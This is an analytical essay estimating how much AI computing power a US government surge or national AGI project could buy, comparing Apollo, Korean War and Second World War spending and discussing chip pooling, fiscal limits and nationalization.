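In the next table, each surge follows the year-by-year pattern of the historical spending it is modeled on, scaled to the share gains above. Year 1 is the first full year after the decision or, for the Second World War, after the fall of France.

| Share gain (points) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-size | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
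| Korea-size | 6 | 9 | 9 | – | – |
| Second World War-size | 8 | 25 | 35 | 35 | – |

The Apollo-size programme spends about $17 billion in its first year and $314 billion in its first three. Assuming the full $264 billion a year from the start would put the three-year total at $792 billion, more than twice as much.

These paths hold GDP and private spending constant. A proper forecast should let both grow and compare each year's total with what companies would have spent that year anyway. Comparing it with 2026 spending would attribute to the state growth that would have happened without it.

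### How higher prices reduce what the money buys

The spending multiple would equal the increase in real quantities only if suppliers could produce any amount at the same price. In practice, buyers who want more have to pay higher prices. The price elasticity of supply, *e*, measures how strongly supply responds to price. If *e* is 1, a 10% higher price increases the quantity supplied by about 10%, and if *e* is 0.5, by about 5%.

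Suppose that *e* stays constant. Write *P* for the price, *Q* for the quantity and *A* for a constant that sets the size of the industry. Then:

Q = A × P^e

Spending is price times quantity:

S = P × Q = A × P^(1+e)

If spending grows by a multiple *M*, the price must therefore grow by M^(1/(1+e)). Putting that price back into the first equation gives the quantity:

quantity multiple = M^(e/(1+e))

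If *e* is 1, the exponent is one half. A budget 5.5 times as large then buys √5.5, or about 2.3, times as much, and the price rises by the same factor.

| Spending multiple | Quantity if *e* = 0.5 | Quantity if *e* = 1 | Quantity if *e* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (Apollo-size) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 5.5 (Korea-size) | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| 18.5 (Second World War-size) | 2.6 | 4.3 | 8.9 |

The bottom row is the least reliable. Nobody has seen an industry's spending multiply by 18.5 within a few years from a base this large, and the elasticity would be very unlikely to stay constant.

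The formula covers everyone's purchases, so it also gives the amount of equipment that companies lose to the state. In the Korea-size case with *e* equal to 1, companies still spend $660 billion, but at 2.3 times the old price they get only 43% of what they used to buy. The state gets 1.9 times the old national total. Extra production supplies 1.3 times that total, and the other 0.6 is equipment that companies would otherwise have bought. In the Apollo-size case, almost half of what the state buys would otherwise have gone to companies.

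Foreign buyers lose out too, because chips trade on a world market. If the world spends $1 trillion a year, slightly less than the forecast in Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026), a Korea-size surge multiplies world spending by about 4. With *e* equal to 1, prices double and American purchases rise 2.8-fold instead of 2.3-fold, because other countries buy less.

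### Supply responds more over time

Prices in 2026 give a rough idea of the elasticity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of the year, while the big cloud companies were increasing their capex by about 70% a year. Those numbers fit an elasticity of 1, at which price rises with the square root of spending, since √1.7 is about 1.3. If spending was doubling, the same price rise implies an elasticity of about 1.6.

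Suppliers would probably respond less than this to a surprise government order, because they had known about most of the 2026 growth well in advance and had already expanded. Rents on existing chips would normally have fallen as better ones arrived, so the true pressure on prices was greater than 30%. Rents can also move differently from purchase prices, so this is only a check on whether 1 is a sensible middle value.

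The elasticity rises over time because suppliers have more ways to respond. In the first few months they can run extra shifts or switch production from other goods. Within two or three years they can finish factories already under construction, and after that they can build new ones. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* finds that getting data centres online quickly matters more to investors' returns than energy costs or tax incentives, which suggests that buyers can't simply pay to skip the queues for permits and power.

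Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 in the first year of a Korea-size surge, 1 in the second and 2 in the third. These values are assumptions. The state adds 6 points in the first year, which quadruples total spending, but real purchases rise to only 1.6 times the baseline. They reach 2.3 times the baseline in the second year and 3.1 times in the third, although the budget is the same in both years. A government that expects to need the equipment in the third year would do better to place firm orders early and take delivery later than to spend everything at once.

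### Epoch AI's estimate of a national project

In July 2025, Berg and Ho calculated how large a training run the United States could carry out if it spent 0.8% of GDP, NASA's peak share, each year for three years.

| Step | Value | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $244 billion | $244 billion |
| Share spent on hardware | × 0.8 | $195 billion |
| Computing power per dollar in the first year | × 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s | 4.3 × 10^21 FLOP/s |
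| Three years of purchases, with each dollar buying 30% more every year | × (1 + 1.3 + 1.69) | 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP/s |
| Less precise, 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast | × 2 | 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP/s |
| Fraction of top speed achieved | × 0.4 | 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP/s |
| 100 days | × 8.64 million seconds | 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP |

That is about 5,700 times their figure for GPT-4. They round it to 10,000 times in their post, which fits their larger main estimate of 2 × 10^29 FLOP for the end of 2027.

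For the larger estimate, Berg and Ho used a second method. They extended the trend in Nvidia's sales to American customers and assumed that a national project could use nearly all of the chips, equal to about 27 million H100s, which they say would produce about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives an H100 a top speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 27 million chips would produce about 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, so Berg and Ho's estimate must rest on a more generous assumption.

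The first method estimates what an Apollo-size budget could buy. The second assumes the project pools companies' chips, so it needs no state money on top of what companies were already on course to spend. The results are similar only because the budget Berg and Ho chose happened to match the trend in private purchases.

Both methods depend on optimistic assumptions. The first assumes that the project spends at Apollo's peak rate from the start. Both assume that every chip goes to a single run, leaving none for experiments, though Berg and Ho acknowledge that preparing such a large run takes time. Neither method accounts for any effect of the extra demand on prices, or for the possibility that a war over Taiwan would cut off the chip supply.

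Berg and Ho's estimate that the 27 million chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power looks too low. Judging by Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 needed about 1.1 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing power. At that rate, 27 million would need almost 30 gigawatts, or about 15 if efficiency improved by 40% a year for two more years. Berg and Ho may have applied the 40% utilization rate to power too, but a chip that achieves 40% of its top speed can still draw most of its maximum power. These higher figures weaken their conclusion that power wouldn't be a bottleneck, which relied on 8.8 gigawatts of gas plants planned for 2027.

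### Updating the chip prices and the baseline

The Apollo-size budget has risen from $244 billion to $264 billion a year, and chip performance per dollar has risen proportionally more. According to Epoch AI's price data, Nvidia's GB200 gives 1.76 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 did in 2025, and the newer GB300 gives 2.33 times. The performance an average dollar bought grew by 45% a year between 2023 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation, compared with the 30% Berg and Ho assumed.

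With these values, the first method gives between 2.6 × 10^29 and 3.4 × 10^29 FLOP, more than twice the original estimate. The project would own the equivalent of 38 to 50 million H100s after three years.

The lower figure, based on the GB200, is safer. The price data cover only the chips, so the calculation assumes that servers and networking have become cheaper in proportion. The chips' advantage also depends on numerical precision. IFP, an American think tank, notes that the generation that includes the GB300 is substantially more powerful than the H100's generation at 4-bit precision, which is coarser than the 8-bit precision in Berg and Ho's calculation.

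Two corrections then bring the estimate back down to between 1.1 × 10^29 and 1.4 × 10^29 FLOP, very close to Berg and Ho's starting figure. First, spending that built up as NASA's did would buy about half as much computing power in three years as spending at the peak rate from the start. Second, an Apollo-size surge would raise prices by about 18% if *e* is 1.

The result means less than it did in 2025, though, because the private baseline has grown so much that an Apollo-size programme would buy less computing capacity in three years than the world had before the programme started. Buyers worldwide had acquired the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Even if growth slowed slightly to threefold, the total would reach about 60 million by the end of 2026.

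### New money and pooled chips

Pooling existing chips adds nothing to the country's total computing power, but a state can do it much faster than it can build data centres.

Epoch AI estimates how much computing power five leading American developers used in December 2025, measured in H100-equivalents: OpenAI 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1.00 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. Pooling all 6.1 million would give one project 3.5 times as much as OpenAI, the largest of the five, had. The estimate for DeepMind is especially uncertain. If DeepMind had 2.5 million, the top of Epoch's range, it would be the largest, and the pooled project would have only 2.8 times as much. Both multiples are below the gain of 4 to 5 times that Berg and Ho estimated.

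A more aggressive government could also take over the cloud companies. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they keep that share, they will own about 43 million of the roughly 60 million H100-equivalents expected at the end of 2026. That is about as many as three years of Apollo-size spending would buy at the full rate. Some of these chips are abroad, where an American order would be harder to enforce. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from these companies, so adding the developers' 6.1 million to the cloud companies' total would count many chips twice.

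To compare pooling with new money, suppose that all five developers quadruple their computing power in 2026, as Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to do. They would then have about 24 million H100-equivalents, 7 million of them at OpenAI. The table adds one year of state spending at the full rate, using the GB200's price and an elasticity of 1.

| New state spending | Chips bought in one year (million H100-equivalents) | Project's total with pooling (million) | Multiple of the largest developer | Gain from pooling | Further gain from new money |
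|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Apollo-size | 7 | 31 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Korea-size | 40 | 64 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Second World War-size | 84 | 109 | 16 | 3.5 | 4.4 |

Pooling the five developers' chips contributes more than an Apollo-size or even a Korea-size budget. A single 100-day run on the pooled chips would produce about 1.7 × 10^29 FLOP, more than Berg and Ho's estimate for three years of Apollo-size spending.

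However, the pooled chips wouldn't all be available for training. OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training in 2025, and the rest served its customers. A government that took all of OpenAI's computing power would have to switch off products that about a billion people use. The five developers' chips also come from different manufacturers and sit in different places, which makes it hard to use them together for one training run.

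Pooling existing chips is a one-time gain, while new spending can add more each year. Epoch AI puts the typical life of a chip at three to six years, so a state that pooled the existing chips and then stopped buying would lose most of its advantage within a few years.

### The range of results

The table covers private baselines from 1.4% to 2.5% of GDP and elasticities from 0.5 to 3. The last row uses the middle estimate of real purchases to show how far a surge would bring purchases forward in time. According to Epoch AI, 2.7 times as much computing power was installed in 2025 as in 2024, so a surge that multiplied purchases by 2.7 would bring them forward by one year.

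| | Apollo-size | Korea-size | Second World War-size |
|---|---|---|---|
| New money a year at the peak | $264 billion | $3.0 trillion | $11.6 trillion |
| Years from the decision to near the peak | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Spending multiple | 1.3–1.6 | 4.6–7.4 | 15–26 |
| Multiple of real purchases, middle estimate | 1.2 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Multiple of real purchases, range | 1.1–1.4 | 1.7–4.5 | 2.5–12 |
| Time by which purchases come forward | 2 months | 10 months | 18 months |

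The time savings look small because private purchases were already growing quickly. If private growth slowed, the same surge would save more time. In a year when purchases would otherwise have grown by only 50%, a Korea-size surge would bring them forward by about two years.

For a large surge, the elasticity of supply matters most. Raising it from 0.5 to 3 doubles what a Korea-size budget buys, from 1.8 to 3.6 times the baseline. Halving the share gain to 4.5 points has a smaller effect, lowering the middle estimate from 2.3 to 1.8. Forecasters would therefore improve their estimates more by studying chip factories and power connections than by determining whether the Korean gain was 8 or 9 points.

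The private baseline comes next, since raising it from 1.4% to 2.5% of GDP lowers the middle estimate for a Korea-size surge from 2.7 to 2.1. The biggest uncertainty about the size of a single project is how many existing chips the state can pool. For a single training run, another major uncertainty is how long the chips can run, since 200 days produce twice as many FLOP as 100. A trillion-dollar error in GDP would change the budget by only 3%.

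## Where the historical comparisons fail

The historical benchmarks are probably too high as forecasts of what a government will spend on AI, but they may be too low as estimates of what a whole country could spend, because companies and investors would supply much of the money.

### Only the surges made the list

Forecasters study the Manhattan Project, Apollo and the Korean War because governments spent heavily on them. These cases therefore show how large a spending surge becomes once it happens, but forecasters should expect a much smaller increase after a typical alarm. If one alarm in four raised spending by 9 percentage points of GDP, as the Korean War did, and the other three had no effect, the average increase would be 2.25 points.

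AI has so far caused alarms but no surge in spending. The largest federal commitment is to President Trump's Genesis Mission. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to it by July, across 278 projects. That is far more than the Department of Energy first announced, but even if the agencies spent it all in one year, it would be about 0.015% of GDP. In October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under his intelligence director, Jay Clayton, but it is a task force rather than a spending programme. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and on the consequences of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

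The best defence of the benchmarks is that the spending overhang assumes decisive returns, so it makes sense to study governments that already expected them. Choosing only those governments does little harm to an estimate of the spending ceiling. But a forecast based on the benchmarks will be much too high unless it is multiplied by the chance that a surge happens at all.

### Less room in the economy and the budget

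American mobilization in 1940 could draw on the unemployed, but a surge today would have to take most of its workers from other jobs, which makes the Second World War benchmark far too high. This is less of a problem for the Korean War benchmark, because unemployment was only 5% when that war began. Data centres also need fewer workers at home than an army does. By Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate, computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus, and much of that equipment comes from abroad.

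The public finances are a more serious difference. Federal debt held by the public was a little under half of GDP in 1940 and about 80% in 1950, though by then the budget was moving into surplus. Debt is now about 100% of GDP, and the government is running a deficit of roughly 6% of GDP even without a recession. Interest payments are a little over 3% of GDP, more than twice their share at the end of the Second World War. Spending on Social Security and the federal health programmes is about 11% of GDP, and cutting it would be very unpopular.

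If the government borrowed for a Korea-size surge, with spending above its starting level by 6% of GDP in the first year and 9% in each of the next two, debt would rise by 24 points of GDP. At an interest rate of 4%, that would add interest of about 1% of GDP a year, which is expensive but possible. Paying for the surge through taxes, as Truman mostly did, would mean raising federal revenue by about half, from 17% of GDP to 26%. A surge on the scale of the Second World War, if the government borrowed for all of it, would add about 100 points of debt in four years.

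Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a counterexample in *IV. The Project*, another essay in his *Situational Awareness* series. In the spring of 2020, Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP within weeks to respond to COVID-19, although debt was already high. This is good evidence that legislators can ignore fiscal limits when they are frightened. But most of the money replaced households' and businesses' lost income, so it didn't have to buy scarce equipment, and interest rates were close to zero. Fiscal limits hardly affect an Apollo-size programme, but they make the Korean benchmark somewhat too high, especially for a surge that has to last.

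### Chips that a war could cut off

The programmes of the 1940s bought mostly American goods, whereas an AI programme would depend on a few foreign suppliers, above all in Taiwan. A war over Taiwan is one of the more likely reasons for an American president to ask for an enormous AI budget, and it would also stop many of the chips from arriving. The government could still pay for buildings and power, which make up a third of a campus's cost, but they would be of little use without the chips.

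The Manhattan Project depended on foreign supplies too. Most of its uranium ore came from the Belgian Congo, but about 1,200 tons was already in a warehouse on Staten Island when the Army needed it. A state could stockpile chips in the same way, but they would go out of date. Aschenbrenner suggests an alliance of democracies that would include Japan and South Korea because of their part in the chip supply chain. An alliance could secure supplies in peacetime but couldn't guarantee shipments from a war zone. The benchmarks therefore overstate how much computing power a wartime budget could buy, even if the money is available.

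### No Moon landing to aim for

The Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project and Apollo with energy research on four criteria: funding, perceived threat, clarity of the goal and the customer for the technology. The two successful programmes each had a single goal and a single customer, and were responding to a military or political rival, whereas the threat behind energy research was mainly economic.

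AI passes only part of this test. A rival could certainly pose the threat, but without an agreed definition of AGI, a president couldn't easily tell Congress when the programme would be finished. Companies already sell AI to the public, and a government that funded one laboratory would be accused of picking winners, a complaint the Congressional Research Service also describes in energy policy.

Several writers made a broader version of this objection in 2026. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, warns that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls AI and the bomb polar opposites because the American government started the bomb project, oversaw all of it and understood the science. The historian Adam Tooze, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"), points out that the main figures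 in AI are business people with huge conflicts of interest. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential dangers, people immediately suspected them of wanting rules that would protect their own companies. Roosevelt's scientists had no such financial stake, which probably made their warnings easier to believe.

Apollo and the Manhattan Project are too optimistic as models for one focused AI project, because AI lacks the single goal and customer that each of them had. This matters much less for a country's total spending on AI. Rearmament after 1950 went ahead without a single goal, and a programme with no defined end point may last longer because nobody can declare it complete.

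### Investors can pay for AI

The Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project had no paying customers. AI companies earn revenue, so they can raise money without a legislature's vote. Van Nieuwerburgh describes an increasingly common arrangement in which a company, instead of building every data centre with its own cash, rents one from a joint venture. The venture is partly owned by investment funds and borrows from banks and private lenders, so outside investors own much of the equipment the company uses.

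A government can add to private investment in AI at little cost to its budget. American budget rules record a loan guarantee at its expected loss, not at the full value of the loan. If officials guarantee $100 billion of loans to data-centre builders and expect to lose 10%, the budget records a cost of $10 billion. The Genesis Mission attracts private money more directly. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon have committed over $2.4 billion to it, according to Mother Jones' *Trump calls on AI to speed up science* (2026), about half as much as the federal agencies have.

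Private investment can also fall. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that repayment of long-term debts now depends on uncertain demand for AI and on the credit of a few large tenants. If that demand disappointed investors, they would spend less, and a government might have to spend heavily just to keep total investment level. As benchmarks, the old programmes are still too low for what a country can invest in AI while customers keep paying, but not for what the government itself would spend.

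### Taking control without buying

A state can gain the use of computing power without paying to build it, for example by pooling the leading developers' chips, and it can also take shares in the companies. OpenAI has suggested giving the federal government a 5% stake, worth about $43 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Black Engineer's *America's New AI and Quantum Tech Strategy*. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on the biggest AI companies, payable in shares. At the same valuation, the government's half of OpenAI alone would be worth $426 billion, or 1.3% of GDP. That is three times the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, but it would not appear as spending.

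Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalization usually begins with government stakes, subsidies, contracts and control over who gets computing power, and that by this standard it has already begun. The idea also has support in both American parties. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) mocks Republicans for handing the government stakes in private companies.

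The law is the main obstacle to going further. In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea, Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. Congress could authorize such a seizure, but the Constitution would still require fair compensation for the property taken. The government also can't use shares to fund chip purchases unless it sells them. A budget benchmark underestimates how much computing power a state could control, especially if the government is willing to use its legal powers.

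### An economy that grows during the surge

Unlike building more tanks, building more AI might make American factories more productive. In an optimistic scenario, *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) assumes that transformative AI raises economic growth to 30% a year. At that rate, GDP would be 2.2 times as large after three years. Spending 9% of GDP would then provide about as much money as 20% did at the start, and would leave about twice the original GDP for everything else.

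There is little sign of such growth yet. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* cites a St. Louis Fed analysis that attributed about 38% of American growth in the first nine months of 2025 to AI-related spending. That figure, which some economists dispute, measures the effect of investing in AI, not the extra output that AI produces. Data centres also have to open before they can raise productivity. This difference makes the benchmarks too low only if AI becomes much more useful during the few years a surge takes.

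### What would be worth spending

Past budgets show what governments have paid, which may not match what is worth paying. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of a life rather than the usual megaprojects. American regulators put that value at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones also notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost activity to limit COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%.

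In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk that AI kills everyone. The best division satisfies:

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here *s* is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when that spending rises by 1%. δ is the remaining risk, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones's rough values are η = 0.01, δ = 1% and *v* = 180, which give 1.8% of GDP.

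Jones's full calculation assumes a 1% risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The calculation gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs. It was zero in 33.1%, typically because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. According to Gilson (2026), Jones told Stanford's business school in January 2026 that spending should be at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

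Spending 15.8% of GDP a year looks too high on Jones's own numbers. Over ten years it would cost 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. It would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the model appears to include the benefits of ten years' spending but the cost of only one. Correcting this has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. With the other assumptions unchanged, a 1% risk then justifies no spending, a risk of about 2.6% justifies spending 1% of GDP, a 5% risk justifies 8.3%, and a 10% risk justifies 15.8%.

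The case for large spending still holds for anyone who accepts higher estimates of the risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Growiec and Prettner find that even a risk of about 1% would justify permanently giving up at least 10% of annual consumption to avoid disaster. But that is the value of removing the danger completely, and it doesn't show whether government spending can do so.

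The weak point in all such calculations is how much risk each dollar removes. A commenter on *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks about this and worries that $100 billion a year might do more harm than good. People who work on AI safety often accuse one another of making the problem worse. Jones's model allows for useless spending but not harmful spending. There are also far too few safety researchers to absorb such a budget quickly.

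The cost of one bomb project does not measure the value of preventing a catastrophe, so the benchmarks could be much lower than what would be worth spending.

### Chips have to be replaced

Hanford's plutonium reactors ran for decades, whereas an AI chip typically lasts three to six years. Suppose a state spends $264 billion a year, the Apollo-size budget, for three years. About two-thirds of the total, or $540 billion, would go to computing equipment. If the equipment lasts four years, replacing it at the same price would cost $135 billion a year, just over half of the original annual budget.

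The cost of replacing chips depends on whether the state wants to maintain its computing capacity or its lead over a rival. If chips keep giving 45% more performance per dollar each year, the same computing power will cost less than a quarter as much after four years, so a government that only wants to keep its old capacity could cut its budget sharply. Staying ahead of a rival requires continued spending, because the rival can buy the better chips too.

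Apollo's budget peaked early and then fell steeply, so using it as a benchmark probably underestimates spending in the later years of an AI race. But the need to keep paying could also deter a finance ministry from starting, in which case the benchmarks would be too high. Waiting also becomes more attractive, since next year's chips will be better value.

### Budgets that move slower than AI

American agencies start preparing a budget about 18 months before the fiscal year begins. If the world's AI computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it will grow about sixfold in that time, so the plan could be out of date before any of the money is spent.

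Governments can raise spending faster in an emergency, as Truman did when the Korean War began in 1950, but even his surge took about two years to near its peak. Aschenbrenner expects AI to be rapidly automating AI research by 2028 or 2029. If he is right, a surge the size of Truman's that began in late 2027 would near its peak only after much of the AI race was over.

If AI progresses quickly enough, wartime and megaproject benchmarks would be too high, because the decisive years would pass before most of the money arrived. Faster progress could also frighten a government into spending more than any earlier case suggests. I think it is more likely to change the method than the amount, since a government in a hurry would have more reason to pool existing chips or guarantee private loans than to wait for an ordinary budget.

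### A frightened government might slow AI down

Using any of these benchmarks means assuming that a government convinced of AI's importance will want more of it. In September 2026, however, the heads of two leading AI companies asked for government oversight. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) describes an essay in which Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls on states to slow the race, coordinate with one another and support close scrutiny inside AI labs. Sam Altman of OpenAI also wants a federal regulatory framework, and neither man mentions nationalization.

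Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, thinks the companies mainly want the state to take over their legal liabilities and secure their finances. Palantir sells software to governments, so he isn't neutral either. The calls still show that belief in AI's power can lead to demands for limits. If a government capped the size of training runs, AI spending might fall below what companies would have spent anyway, and every benchmark would be too high.

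Governments can also combine restraint with heavy spending. After 1945 the American government tightly controlled nuclear technology at home and tried to stop other countries from building bombs. It also spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996, according to a Brookings estimate that Tooze cites. A government could likewise restrict private AI while paying for its own. Jones suggests doing both on a smaller scale by taxing AI chips to fund safety research.

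### Will there be a national project?

Aschenbrenner predicts that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In his account, as AI approaches AGI, a frightening event, such as an AI system helping novices make biological weapons, persuades Washington that AI will decide the military balance. Officials realize that start-ups can't protect their models from Chinese spies, and they refuse to leave such a powerful weapon under a chief executive's control. The leading laboratories merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power.

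Aschenbrenner doesn't think the government has to employ the researchers. The laboratories might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the cloud companies. He says his main claim is a prediction, though he also argues that such a project is the only sane option.

Critics of the Manhattan Project comparison argue that armies depend on many technologies developed without such a program. Private companies developed most of the world's electricity supply, and governments became their customers. A state can buy ordinary inputs like electricity on the open market and keep only the last steps of making a weapon secret, since plenty of electricity doesn't enable a rival to build a stealth bomber. Nuclear weapons are unusual because governments control so much of their production.

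Which comparison fits AI better depends on how much work it takes to turn a trained model into a military advantage. If an army has to add its own data, software and equipment, AI is more like electricity, and the government can protect those additions without taking over the industry. If a stolen model could plan operations and design weapons almost unaided, it would be more like a finished bomb, and Aschenbrenner's argument about security would be hard to answer.

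Altman has said that it might be better if AGI were built as a government project, but that this "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory", Futurism reports. Kalash also considers outright seizure unlikely in most democracies and expects state control to grow in smaller steps. The American response in 2026, with a task force and a $5 billion research programme, fits Kalash's account better than Aschenbrenner's. But Aschenbrenner's deadline hasn't passed, and his forecasts of private investment have held up well.

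He also combines the prediction that the state will take control with the prediction that it will spend trillions, though the two need separate estimates. A merger of private laboratories under Pentagon supervision could give the state control without trillions in state spending.
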